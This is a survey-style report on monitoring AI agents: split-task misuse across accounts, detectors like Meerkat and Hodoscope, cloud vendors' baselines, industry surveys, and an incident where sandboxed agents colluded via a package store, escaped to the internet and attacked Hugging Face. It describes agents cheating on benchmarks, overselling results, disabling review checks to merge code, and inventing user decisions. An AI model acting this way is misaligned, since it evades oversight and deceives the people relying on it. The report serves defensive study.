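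A monitor that tracks a whole account needs a rule for which messages to keep. The simplest rule is to keep only the latest ones, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that harmless messages then push out earlier harmful ones. The paper instead proposes keeping a buffer of the most suspicious prompts in the user's history, regardless of age, and having a language model search it for a pattern. Brown and colleagues' clusters use the same kind of memory, but it is shared among accounts.

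A buffer like this works only if each piece looks at least slightly suspicious by itself. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead records what a user has obtained. Experts list the components of each kind of attack. The system marks every component that any of the user's sessions has produced and never removes a mark, so harmless sessions cannot dilute the evidence. The system flags the user when the marks cover a chosen share of one attack's components.

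This requires someone to have listed the attack beforehand, and it assumes the attacker uses only one account. Permanent marks could also eventually implicate innocent users. A web developer who keeps one account for years might produce a log-in page, a script for sending email and most of the other parts of a phishing kit.

Isak and Dressman also measured how much an attacker gains from using separate sessions. They gave nine models two harmful tasks in three ways: in one request, over several turns of a conversation, or in separate sessions. The average success rate was 18.7% with one request, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% with separate sessions. But dividing the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

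Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to catch a task split into parts. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just read more history missed the side task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

Pramod and colleagues also examined whether monitors flag harm at the right time. In one example, an agent commits to a harmful step at message 25 and completes the attacker's goal at message 68. A flag at message 1 comes before any evidence, and a flag at message 71 comes too late. They scored 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, in which a language model wrote the agent's messages. On split tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95. But every configuration was poor at raising its first flag between the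 first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, and this timing matters more to an operator who wants to stop the theft.

### When harmless users ask for the same things

In the test by Brown and colleagues, the harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, while all the attacks came from security exercises. A cluster full of security work was therefore likely to belong to an attacker. On a real service, such a cluster would also include work by students and people testing their own company's defences.

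Sun and colleagues, whose proof about unlinked accounts appeared earlier, tested this harder case. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that their attacks needed. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Their adaptation of the cluster monitor blocked nothing within those limits, so every attack succeeded. The best defence that stayed within both limits stopped only about 2% of attacks in the main test.

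The adapted monitor separated requests for the relevant code from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.97. But its AUC for separating the attackers' requests from their harmless counterparts was 0.50, the same as guessing, once the researchers had removed a telltale phrase from the harmless ones. The test is deliberately hard, because the two sets of requests are meant to differ only in who collects the answers. It also covers only invented programming tasks, and nobody knows how often real users ask for the same pieces as attackers do.

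That frequency strongly affects how often attacks succeed. With one harmless counterpart for each attack request, a defence that judged a running summary of earlier requests held attackers to 40% success on their first attempt. With about 12 counterparts, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time against every defence within the limits. The content of the background in the earlier experiment may therefore matter more than its size, since 100 conversations about web pages are easier to tell from an attack than 12 about the same exploit.

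*TwinGate* (2026), a detector for mixed traffic without account information, had the same difficulty. It retrieves earlier requests that seem to share the current one's purpose. In its own tests, it outperformed a monitor that used a window of requests and whose false positive rate was above 10%. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests, and the setting that met both limits stopped no attacks.

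### Searching stored runs for a witness set

An investigator with stored records can search for longer and look at what happened afterwards. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat, a system that searches such records for a witness set, which is a group of traces that together show a violation even if no single trace does. The three runs of the database theft form a witness set, but a fourth run that only resizes a picture would not belong to it.

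The investigator first states a rule in plain language, for example that no group of answers may combine into help with a cyberattack. Meerkat embeds all the traces and arranges them in nested clusters. A language-model agent then searches the clusters. It reads summaries and suspicious traces, compares them with normal ones, forms a hypothesis about which traces belong together, and checks it against the full text. It returns a verdict on the whole collection, the witness sets it found, and a score for each trace.

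The researchers tested this on collections of up to 120 or 600 traces. Each collection hid six traces from one split task among about 20 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The measure was average precision, which shows how near the top of the ranking the harmful traces come and equals 1 when all six come first. A random order scores about the same as the harmful traces' share of the collection, which is 0.05 for 120 traces and 0.01 for 600.

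| Subject and collection size | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Statistical method | Buffer | Single-trace monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| Hacking, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.332 | 0.229 | 0.199 |
| Hacking, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Hacking, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | 0.053 | 0.021 | – |
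| Biology, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.176 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| Biology, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.246 | 0.095 | – |
| Biology, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Biology, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 | – |

The paper highlights its result on the large biology collection with Qwen3.5, where Meerkat scored 0.142 and the single-trace monitor scored 0.012, no better than a random order. Reading traces together evidently helps. But an agent that searched the same collection without clusters did nearly as well as Meerkat, scoring 0.138, and on the large hacking collection with the same model, that agent scored 0.456 and Meerkat 0.098. Meerkat was the best method in only four of the eight settings, so the paper's claim that it beat the other methods in every evaluation is overstated. Some of the averages may also rest on few cases,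 since the paper reports a spread of zero for three of the scores without clusters.

The statistical method, which combines single-trace scores with the size and tightness of each cluster, provides better evidence for using clusters. In a separate comparison on large hacking collections, the raw scores had an average precision of 0.036, and adding the clusters raised it to 0.130. Even at that level, a reviewer would read roughly seven traces for each one that belonged to the attack. Every misuse collection contained an attack, so these tests don't measure the false alarm rate on collections without one.

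More reasoning appears to help with hard cases. On one large hacking collection, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. They counted a run as successful if it ranked the traces better than chance. One run in ten succeeded at the lowest level and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven even if effort made no difference. Runs also tended to either succeed clearly or fail clearly, and an investigator without the answers could not tell whether a run had succeeded.

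Meerkat depends heavily on its embeddings. The researchers used full access to the embedding model to alter the harmful traces so that the traces scattered among unrelated clusters. Average precision on ten cases fell from 0.10 to 0.01. The testers of the live monitor had found a similar weakness.

### Cheating in a public benchmark

The most convincing result for Meerkat comes from records that nobody had prepared as a test. Stein and colleagues used it to examine 364 successful runs from the top-ranked submission to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark for command-line agents. The submission's software gave the agent a file of guidelines that is not part of the benchmark. On one task, the file contained the expected answer. On another, in every successful run, the agent immediately wrote down the correct solution and attributed it to the guidelines, without doing the required analysis.

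The researchers confirmed cheating in nine runs. They also replaced the results of every run that mentioned the guidelines with those of the next-best submission using the same model, which lowered the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7% and the rank from first to fourteenth. This probably exaggerates the effect of cheating, because much of the guidance looked like ordinary advice about installing software. Removing only the confirmed cases lowered the score modestly.

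Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 found both patterns and raised one false positive, GPT-5.4 found one pattern and raised three, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither and raised four. The discovery shows that an agent can search a large collection well, but it is weaker evidence about split tasks, because a reader could recognise the cheating in a single run. On benchmarks where each violation fits in one trace, a single-trace monitor often did about as well as Meerkat.

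### Comparing one group of runs with another

Users of both systems described so far must specify what kind of harm to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. The tool compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks, and shows a person which actions are unusually common in one group.

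It splits each run into single actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects, so a search for a function in one program resembles the same kind of search in another. The tool embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. At each point on the map it calculates

density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

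and colours the areas where the result is high. It also suggests an order for review, which favours these areas but spreads the choices out so that the person doesn't read twenty copies of one action.

Using the tool, the researchers found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. The project's stored history still contained the original code. MiniMax-M2.5's actions were unusually concentrated on browsing this history, and when the researchers inspected them, they saw the model copying the original code. After the organisers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

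A language model acting as judge might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the trick. When they added examples from the tool to a judge's instructions, two weaker models improved, but GPT-5.4-mini's recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%.

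Across three test sets with about 63,000 actions, finding the first confirmed misbehaviour took an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions when reading in the tool's suggested order. Reading in random order took 6, 91 and 29, which is 6 to 23 times as many. These figures assume that the reviewer starts with the group in which the misbehaviour was known to occur. A reviewer who did not know which of Commit0's 15 models to suspect would have had to check the top of several lists, which would still be quick.

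Like any peer comparison, the method misses misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, and a single misbehaving run may be too small to form a visible cluster. It also evaluates each action separately, so it would detect an attack split into parts only if one type of part became common. It could detect thirty export scripts in a week that normally has two, but it would not detect an attack made up of one script, one list of tables and one connection.

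### What each method needs

| | Live clusters (Brown and colleagues) | Meerkat (Stein and colleagues) | Hodoscope (Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must specify | Forbidden uses and thresholds | A rule in plain language | Groups to compare |
| When it works | Before each answer | After the runs | After the runs |
| Who makes the decision | A language model | An agent, whose findings a person can check | A person |
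| Main cost | A second model for a small share of requests | A long search by an agent | About $35 to summarise and embed 11,855 actions |
| Rarest harm tested | 1 conversation in 100 | 1 trace in 100 | 1 action in 90 |

The live monitor is the only one of the three that can stop an attack in progress. The other two are more useful for finding out what has already happened, and could supply new rules for the live monitor. Cost is hard to compare because only Zhong and colleagues give a price. At their rate of about 0.3 cents per action, a fleet with 100,000 runs a day and 20 actions per run would cost roughly $6,000 a day to check, so its operator would have to check only a sample or use a cheaper model. In their tests, cheaper models worked nearly as well.

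Harmless traffic affects the three in different ways. With Qwen3.5 on the biology collections, Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.593 to 0.142 when the harmless traces became five times as numerous. The score for a random order would also have fallen, from 0.05 to 0.01. Meerkat therefore did no worse relative to chance, scoring about 12 times the chance level on the smaller collections and 14 times on the larger ones, but the reviewer still has more harmless traces to read. Additional harmless actions do little damage to Hodoscope's results if they are equally common in all the groups, but they matter more if they are new to one group, because a legitimate new way of working looks as distinctive as a trick.

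### What simulated traffic leaves out

None of these experiments tested harm as rare as in the earlier fleet example, where 10 of 100,000 runs were harmful. The backgrounds were also tidier than real use. If a university course gives 300 students the same security exercise, a live service suddenly receives related, moderately suspicious requests from 300 accounts, much as it would during an attack. A background drawn from benchmark runs is unlikely to contain many such bursts, so the measured false positive rates may be too low. The tests also don't show how clusters behave over a year, when a slow attacker's first request may drop off the list of most suspicious entries before the last one arrives.

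The attacks were also of known types. Brown and colleagues generated theirs with one system, tuned the thresholds on held-out data, and told the second model in its instructions that attackers divide tasks among accounts. For the misuse tests, Stein and colleagues gave Meerkat a rule describing innocent-looking requests whose answers combine into harm. An attack that does not fit the description could be harder to find. The flaw in Commit0 is the best evidence here about unknown behaviour, but it was common, accounting for 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, and the model was not trying to hide it.

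### A company watching its own agents

Inside a company, the records of tasks and requesters described earlier can replace the clusters, and the second model can read each group of related runs together. The experiment by Sun and colleagues includes an ideal version of this defender, which knows who collects the answers and which pieces complete a harmful task. It blocks only the request that would complete the set, so no attack succeeds and no harmless request fails. A real company would know less exactly which pieces are dangerous together and who collects the answers, especially the former, but it would still be much better placed than a public service.

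Similarity in meaning, by contrast, is less useful within a fleet. The 200 invoice agents do nearly the same work, so most of their runs would fall into one cluster whether or not someone had hijacked a few of them. The 300 fraudulent coat refunds would be grouped with the legitimate ones and get equally low suspicion scores. An investigator could ask Meerkat to look for groups of refunds that share an address or a photograph, but once somebody had thought to check for that, a database query could do it with less computation.

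Hodoscope may suit a company better than a public service, because a fleet has natural groups of runs to compare. An operator could compare this week's runs with last week's or, during a staged update, the new model's runs with the old model's. Comparing the two models should make a shortcut that only the new model takes stand out, even if every copy of the new model takes it.

The harm may also end up somewhere the company can inspect. On a public service, the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, but when a company's own coding agents each add a harmless-looking part of a security flaw to a program, the finished flaw is in the company's code. Isak and Dressman cite an experiment, MOSAIC-Bench, in which coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of attempts when the work was split into a series of harmless-looking tickets. Language models that reviewed the resulting changes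 approved about a quarter of them. A reviewer could instead check the combined result of all the tickets, without having to work out which runs were suspicious.

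## Deployed systems, measurements of real use and surveys

By the end of 2026, companies could buy baselines for their agents from several large suppliers or build them from published instructions. The suppliers' documentation is good evidence of what data their products collect and how they process it, but it does not show how much harm the products find or how often they raise false alarms.

### Google's detector

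Google offers a detector for agents that customers run on its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers. First, light statistical and machine-learning models search the logs for unusual sessions, where a session is one conversation with an agent. A slower analysis of each flagged session then produces a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language. The last layer analyzes individual tool calls in the session, including their parameters.

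When the hijacked invoice agent sends out suppliers' bank details, the statistical models might flag the session because the agent used an unusual tool. The session analysis could then show that matching invoices does not involve sending data outside the company, and the tool-call analysis could identify the upload and its destination.

This design saves money because most sessions never reach the expensive analysis. If the statistical models flagged 1% of the harmless sessions in a fleet that runs 100,000 sessions a day, the session analysis would have to process about 1,000 of them daily. But the analysis can't find harmful sessions that the statistical models miss, so if the models catch 80% of them, even a perfect analysis will miss the other 20%. The fraudulent coat refunds described earlier might never reach the analysis, since they use the same tools in the same order as legitimate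 refunds.

The detector works separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down. Google Cloud describes the results as near real-time, but the agent does not wait for them and may complete a payment or an upload before anyone sees an alert. The detector looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. The overview gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these and does not state how much history the statistical models need.

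Customers have to request access through a form and then turn the detector on for each agent. An agent qualifies only if it runs on Google's Agent Runtime and was built with version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. Its logs must include prompts and responses and be stored in Google's US storage region. Agents that don't qualify don't appear in the detector's list, so a security team can't use it as a complete inventory. For example, the list would omit a coding agent that an employee installed on a laptop, and the team may know less about that agent than about any on the list.

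A separate Google product looks for known attack patterns. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, these include reverse shells, which let an outsider send commands to a machine, and connections to known malicious addresses. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* says the product stores nothing unless it identifies an incident. This is good for privacy, but it leaves the product with no record for adding up small harms over several weeks.

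### Amazon's instructions for building a baseline

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes instructions for building baselines with its monitoring tools. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The suggested measures include the number of reasoning steps, how often the agent chooses each tool, the share of tasks it completes and the share it passes to a person. AWS's software learns a range of normal values for each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it.

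Two weeks of data give only a rough estimate of normal variation. If daily totals follow the normal curve, a standard deviation estimated from 14 of them is typically wrong by about 20%, so an alarm set at 3 standard deviations may actually be at 2.4 or 3.6. Across 1,000 agents, an alarm at 2.4 would produce eight false alarms a day, and one at 3.6 would produce about one a week. Four weeks of data reduce the typical error to about 14% but include at most one month end, so an invoice agent's busiest day may look abnormal the first time it occurs.

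AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3 for tokens per session, frequency of tool calls, growth in memory and cost per completed task. If an operator checked one of these measures once a day for 1,000 agents, the warning threshold would produce about 23 false warnings a day for unusually high values. Checking all four would produce about 91. This might be acceptable for a cost report that someone skims in the morning, but the same threshold would be unsuitable for security alerts that each need an investigation.

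The same guidance gives starting thresholds as multiples of normal use, such as five times the average tokens per session or three times the usual rate of tool calls. These should catch an agent stuck in a loop, but would probably miss a hijacked agent that uploads a single file, because one extra call hardly changes either measure.

The choice of measures matters more for security. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests fitting them to the agent's job. A support agent's baseline might track outgoing emails and how often the agent retrieves other customers' records, a coding agent's might track commits and commands, and a data-analysis agent's might track queries and how often they combine tables. Amazon GuardDuty monitors the calls made under each access role (a named set of permissions) and looks for services the agent has never used or unusual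 locations. Use of a new service is useful evidence if the agent has a narrow job, but location is a weak clue, as it is in other monitoring of agents.

AWS recommends updating the baseline with a weekly rolling window for agents under active development, and a monthly or longer one for stable agents. It lists failing to update the baseline after deployment as a mistake. It also presents anomaly detection as a way to notice gradual changes, such as a slow rise in the share of cases that the agent passes to people. These aims conflict because a rolling window makes slow drift part of the baseline. AWS advises operators to compare anomalies with the dates of configuration and model changes, which helps to explain a sudden jump but not a slow rise.

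To keep analysts from ignoring alerts, AWS proposes investigating performance anomalies automatically, sending behavioural anomalies to a person and escalating security anomalies immediately. This requires the operator to classify each anomaly before anyone has investigated it. A faulty connection, new instructions or an attacker could each make an agent suddenly query a database twice as often.

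AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* extends baselines to the fleet level by covering communication between agents. It recommends measuring message rates, response times, how often each workflow runs, the error rate for each pair of agents, and which agents communicate with which. If a support agent sent requests to a payments agent for the first time, the new connection would stand out even if each message looked ordinary.

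Error rates for pairs of agents will often be too noisy to use. A fleet of 200 agents has 19,900 possible pairs, and most will exchange few messages or none. AWS also recommends checking each new connection against a list of permitted ones, which is easier and needs no statistics.

Under Amazon's instructions, software responds to a severe alarm by saving the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations. It also blocks the agent's credentials and directs workflows that depend on the agent to a fallback. AWS warns that stopping the process would not be enough, because the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions. But if 200 invoice agents share an access role, blocking that role because of one agent stops all of them. A false alarm at the end of the month could then delay thousands of payments, particularly since the guidance calls for more than one person to approve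 the agent's return.

### Other products, and the lack of independent tests

On 4 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced a detector that learns the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to add the agent's anomalies to the risk score it already keeps for the owner and the machine. The release listed the detector as due in the fourth quarter, and on 2 December DQ Channels still described several of the announced features as planned.

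According to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*, Exabeam introduced its behavioural analytics for agents in September 2025, starting with agents on Google's Gemini Enterprise, and has since extended the analytics. Exabeam says the logs it uses record who requested an agent, when and from where, which tools the agent used, and how its use changed over time.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of any of these detectors. Buyers cannot compare their recall or false positive rates, and have no figures for estimating how many analysts they would need to handle the alerts.

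*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the closest thing to an outside check, though it covers agents rather than detectors. Independent researchers scored 100 commercial and public agents and found no independent verification for 83% of the defences that earned credit. The scoring rewards suppliers for being open about their products, so a missing verification may reflect poor documentation rather than a weak defence.

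The assessment also found that 37% of the agents have good logging but poor defences for preventing or limiting harm. Another 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitor could plausibly react. A detector that reads logs afterwards could not stop those actions, but it could help a company investigate them and prevent later ones.

### Choosing what to profile

All of these systems need something to attach a profile to. Suppose the finance department that starts 200 short-lived invoice agents every night also starts 50 agents that send payment reminders, and both groups use the same access role. The manager who owns all of them uses a coding assistant for about ten runs a day. After two weeks, the possible profiles look like this:

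| Profile attached to | Runs in the profile | What the profile mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| One process | 1 | Nothing |
| The invoice deployment | 2,800 | Copies that do the same job |
| The access role | 3,500 | Invoices and reminders |
| The owner | 3,640 | Invoices, reminders and coding |

A profile of a single process starts with no history. A deployment is an agent's code, model, instructions and tools as the company has released them. All its copies add to one profile, so the monitor can compare a new copy with that profile from its first second. If none of the 2,800 invoice runs uploaded a file, the department can be 95% confident that uploads occur in fewer than about 0.11% of normal runs, assuming the runs are independent. The first run to upload a file is then clearly unusual. The monitor still has to score each run separately, because one hijacked copy barely changes the deployment's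 nightly total.

An access role is convenient because the cloud provider already logs it. But in this example the reminder agents send email every night, so an invoice agent that starts sending email would look normal for the role. Separate roles would solve this and also let the department block one group without stopping the other.

The owner is a better choice for an assistant whose work follows one person's projects. It also suits the approved agents that, as CrowdStrike points out, run under a real employee's identity. Watching an employee and their agents together can reveal a theft that the employee has divided among several agents. But an employee's new project may make a harmless agent look suspicious, and a manager who owns 250 agents with different jobs has no typical day that is useful as a baseline.

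If each log entry records the process, deployment, role, requester and owner, an operator can have software calculate a profile for any or all of them. These profiles are hard to build when nobody knows which agents exist. One security chief quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gave the example of AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it.

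In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced an inventory of agents on Windows and macOS computers that records who deployed each one. The product also links the user's prompt to the resulting tool calls and to what those calls did on the machine. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI told IT Brew that companies should list their agents and give each one an owner to define its normal behaviour. That is sensible for an agent with a narrow job, but an owner who also built the agent may be inclined to regard whatever it does as normal.

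### How often coding agents misbehave

A detector's precision depends on how common the harm is, and records of real use give some idea of this for coding agents. A 2026 study examined 8,600 sessions, some from the researchers' own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' coding sessions. When its makers described it, *SWE-chat* held 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session.

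The researchers looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that all tests passed when it never ran them. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by skipping a required review. The researchers called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. However, they give these same rates once for the public sessions and once for the whole sample.

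Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written instructions. The researchers revised the instructions after trying them on 100 random sessions and comparing the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every case the judge rated severe, and they reviewed the disagreements. They do not report the final judge's recall or false positive rate, and even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare.

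Suppose the whole procedure had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. An observed rate of 1.9% would then imply a true rate of about 1.1%:

(0.019 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.011.

A false positive rate of 1.9% would produce the same result even if no agent had misbehaved. The researchers read and described several clear cases, so the true rate of misbehavior is not zero. The judge may also have missed some cases. It had trouble with lies of omission, such as an agent presenting its work as ready without mentioning that it skipped a review, because finding them requires checking the entire session.

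The rate also depends heavily on who is using the agent. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because this user's instructions contained explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade. A company with strict rules may find more violations than one with none, and the 1.9% rate may not apply to either. The results also can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

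A baseline would find some of these cases more easily than others. In one session, an agent removed the settings that required a review and a passing test before code could enter a project's main branch. It merged its own code, which went live automatically, and then restored the settings. Few coding runs change such settings, so a detector that tracks rare calls would have a good chance of flagging this session.

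In another session, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. Asking questions and writing files are ordinary actions for a coding agent, so a profile of its tool calls would probably look normal. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to compare the file with the empty answers.

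If the measured rates are roughly right, this kind of misbehaviour is far more common than the harm in the earlier fleet example, which occurred in 10 of 100,000 runs. In that example, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate had a precision of 0.8%. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same detector would have a precision of about 61%. An operator can therefore use it to look for skipped reviews, even though almost all of its alerts for rare thefts would be false.

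Common misbehaviour also contaminates the baseline. If a company builds its baseline from 1,000 supposedly normal coding runs, about 19 of them may contain severe monitor evasion. Software that learns from those runs could treat disabling a review as normal. The company should first check the runs for known kinds of misbehaviour, or at least check those with unusual calls.

Another study of real coding sessions found that misbehaviour tends to persist across neighbouring sessions in the same code repository, so the sessions are not independent. Repositories are therefore worth tracking as well, because ten small violations in one project may be more informative than ten scattered across a company. The overall rate of misbehaviour in that study fell over time, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports by the agents made up a growing share of it.

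### What security teams report

Surveys are weaker evidence than session records, since they record what people believe about their organisations. In November 2026, Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Of the respondents, 46% called their organisation not at all effective at establishing what is normal for agents. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective, so few gave an answer in between. About half said their organisation had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

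Abnormal AI sells baselines for users, applications and agents, so it benefits if companies believe they lack them. The respondents also rated themselves, and their ratings may not match what their systems could detect. That is a greater source of uncertainty than random sampling error, which is only about 4 percentage points on the 46% with 525 answers. It is still notable that nearly half admitted to a weakness, because people usually have little reason to make their own department look worse than it is.

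According to IT Brew, 87% of respondents said behavioural baselines were mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation. About 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, even though fewer had baselines for agents and service accounts than for user sign-ins. Some respondents may have been thinking of old service accounts, which often do the same thing every night and are easier to profile than agents. The survey did not test any of the baselines, so its results cannot confirm this explanation.

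Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to using baselines more widely. Just over half said their organisation typically needs at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. A fleet with 100,000 runs a day would complete about 17,000 more in that time. However, the four-hour figure covers anomalies of every kind, and an operator can pause an agent long before the investigation is finished.

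Another supplier, Trellix, surveyed 600 heads of security. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 95% of their companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months. This figure counts companies rather than runs and includes incidents of any severity, so it does not imply a high base rate per run. A company with 100,000 runs a day would have about 36 incidents a year even if only one run in a million caused one. The respondents estimated that their companies take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond.

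Few companies let software act on an alert without human approval. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 11% said they automatically block an agent that goes beyond its job. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log the agent's behavior.

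## Incident reports: what the signals were and who saw them

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff let a group of agents continue a test after a security alert. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The records of this incident are unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events and, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of the causes. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' traces in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

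Incident reports show which signals existed before the damage and what people did about them, which no benchmark can show. But they are written only after something has gone wrong, so they can't show how often the same signals are harmless.

### How isolated agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI gave every agent its own sandbox, a closed virtual computer, and intended the agents to work alone. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the store, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

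Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

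In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

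### Four signals and the responses to them

The table lists the signals that OpenAI's staff saw before they discovered the attack. The last two columns are analysis, since neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers tested what a baseline would have shown.

| Date | Signal | Response | Baseline for one agent (analysis) | Fleet-level baseline (analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know of the board | A note written to a store meant for downloads | Runs reading what other runs wrote |
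| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Staff investigate and let the run continue | Contact with machines outside the task | Many runs probing the same machines |
| 4–5 July | The package store fails under heavy traffic | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes the tests | Possibly nothing | A rise in total traffic before the failure |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls from the store's own roles | Staff start stopping the runs after five and a half hours | Nothing for an agent, but a clear change for the store's role | Little more |

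The first signal came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run posted the first request for help, asking others to upload a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed the board and some of the forbidden access. OpenAI has not described what the team did next.

An agent that only installs packages has no reason to leave notes in the store, so even the first note would stand out against a profile of that deployment if the log distinguished notes from ordinary downloads. A fleet-level monitor could instead look for runs that read what other runs had written. When every agent is supposed to work alone, there should be no such reads, so a fixed rule would work without a learned baseline. Counting the reads would still have been useful, because the team saw "an agent" doing something odd, and that is easier to dismiss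 than forty runs reading the same note would have been.

The second signal was a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that respond. The alert came one day after agents gained administrator access to the store. Staff traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

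Detection and much of the investigation worked in this case. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but staff may have thought the alert was harmless because they expect agents in a hacking test to probe machines. A baseline of destinations could have helped by separating an agent's assigned target from the rest of the research network. A count of runs probing the same machines could have shown whether the problem was limited to one run.

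Whether the decision was reasonable depends partly on how often OpenAI's tests set off port-sweep alerts, which OpenAI has not published. If there were 40 such alerts that month, stopping for every one would have interrupted about 39 tests unnecessarily, but if there were only two, stopping would have caused little disruption. The staff had also found the message board, so the alert was not their only evidence.

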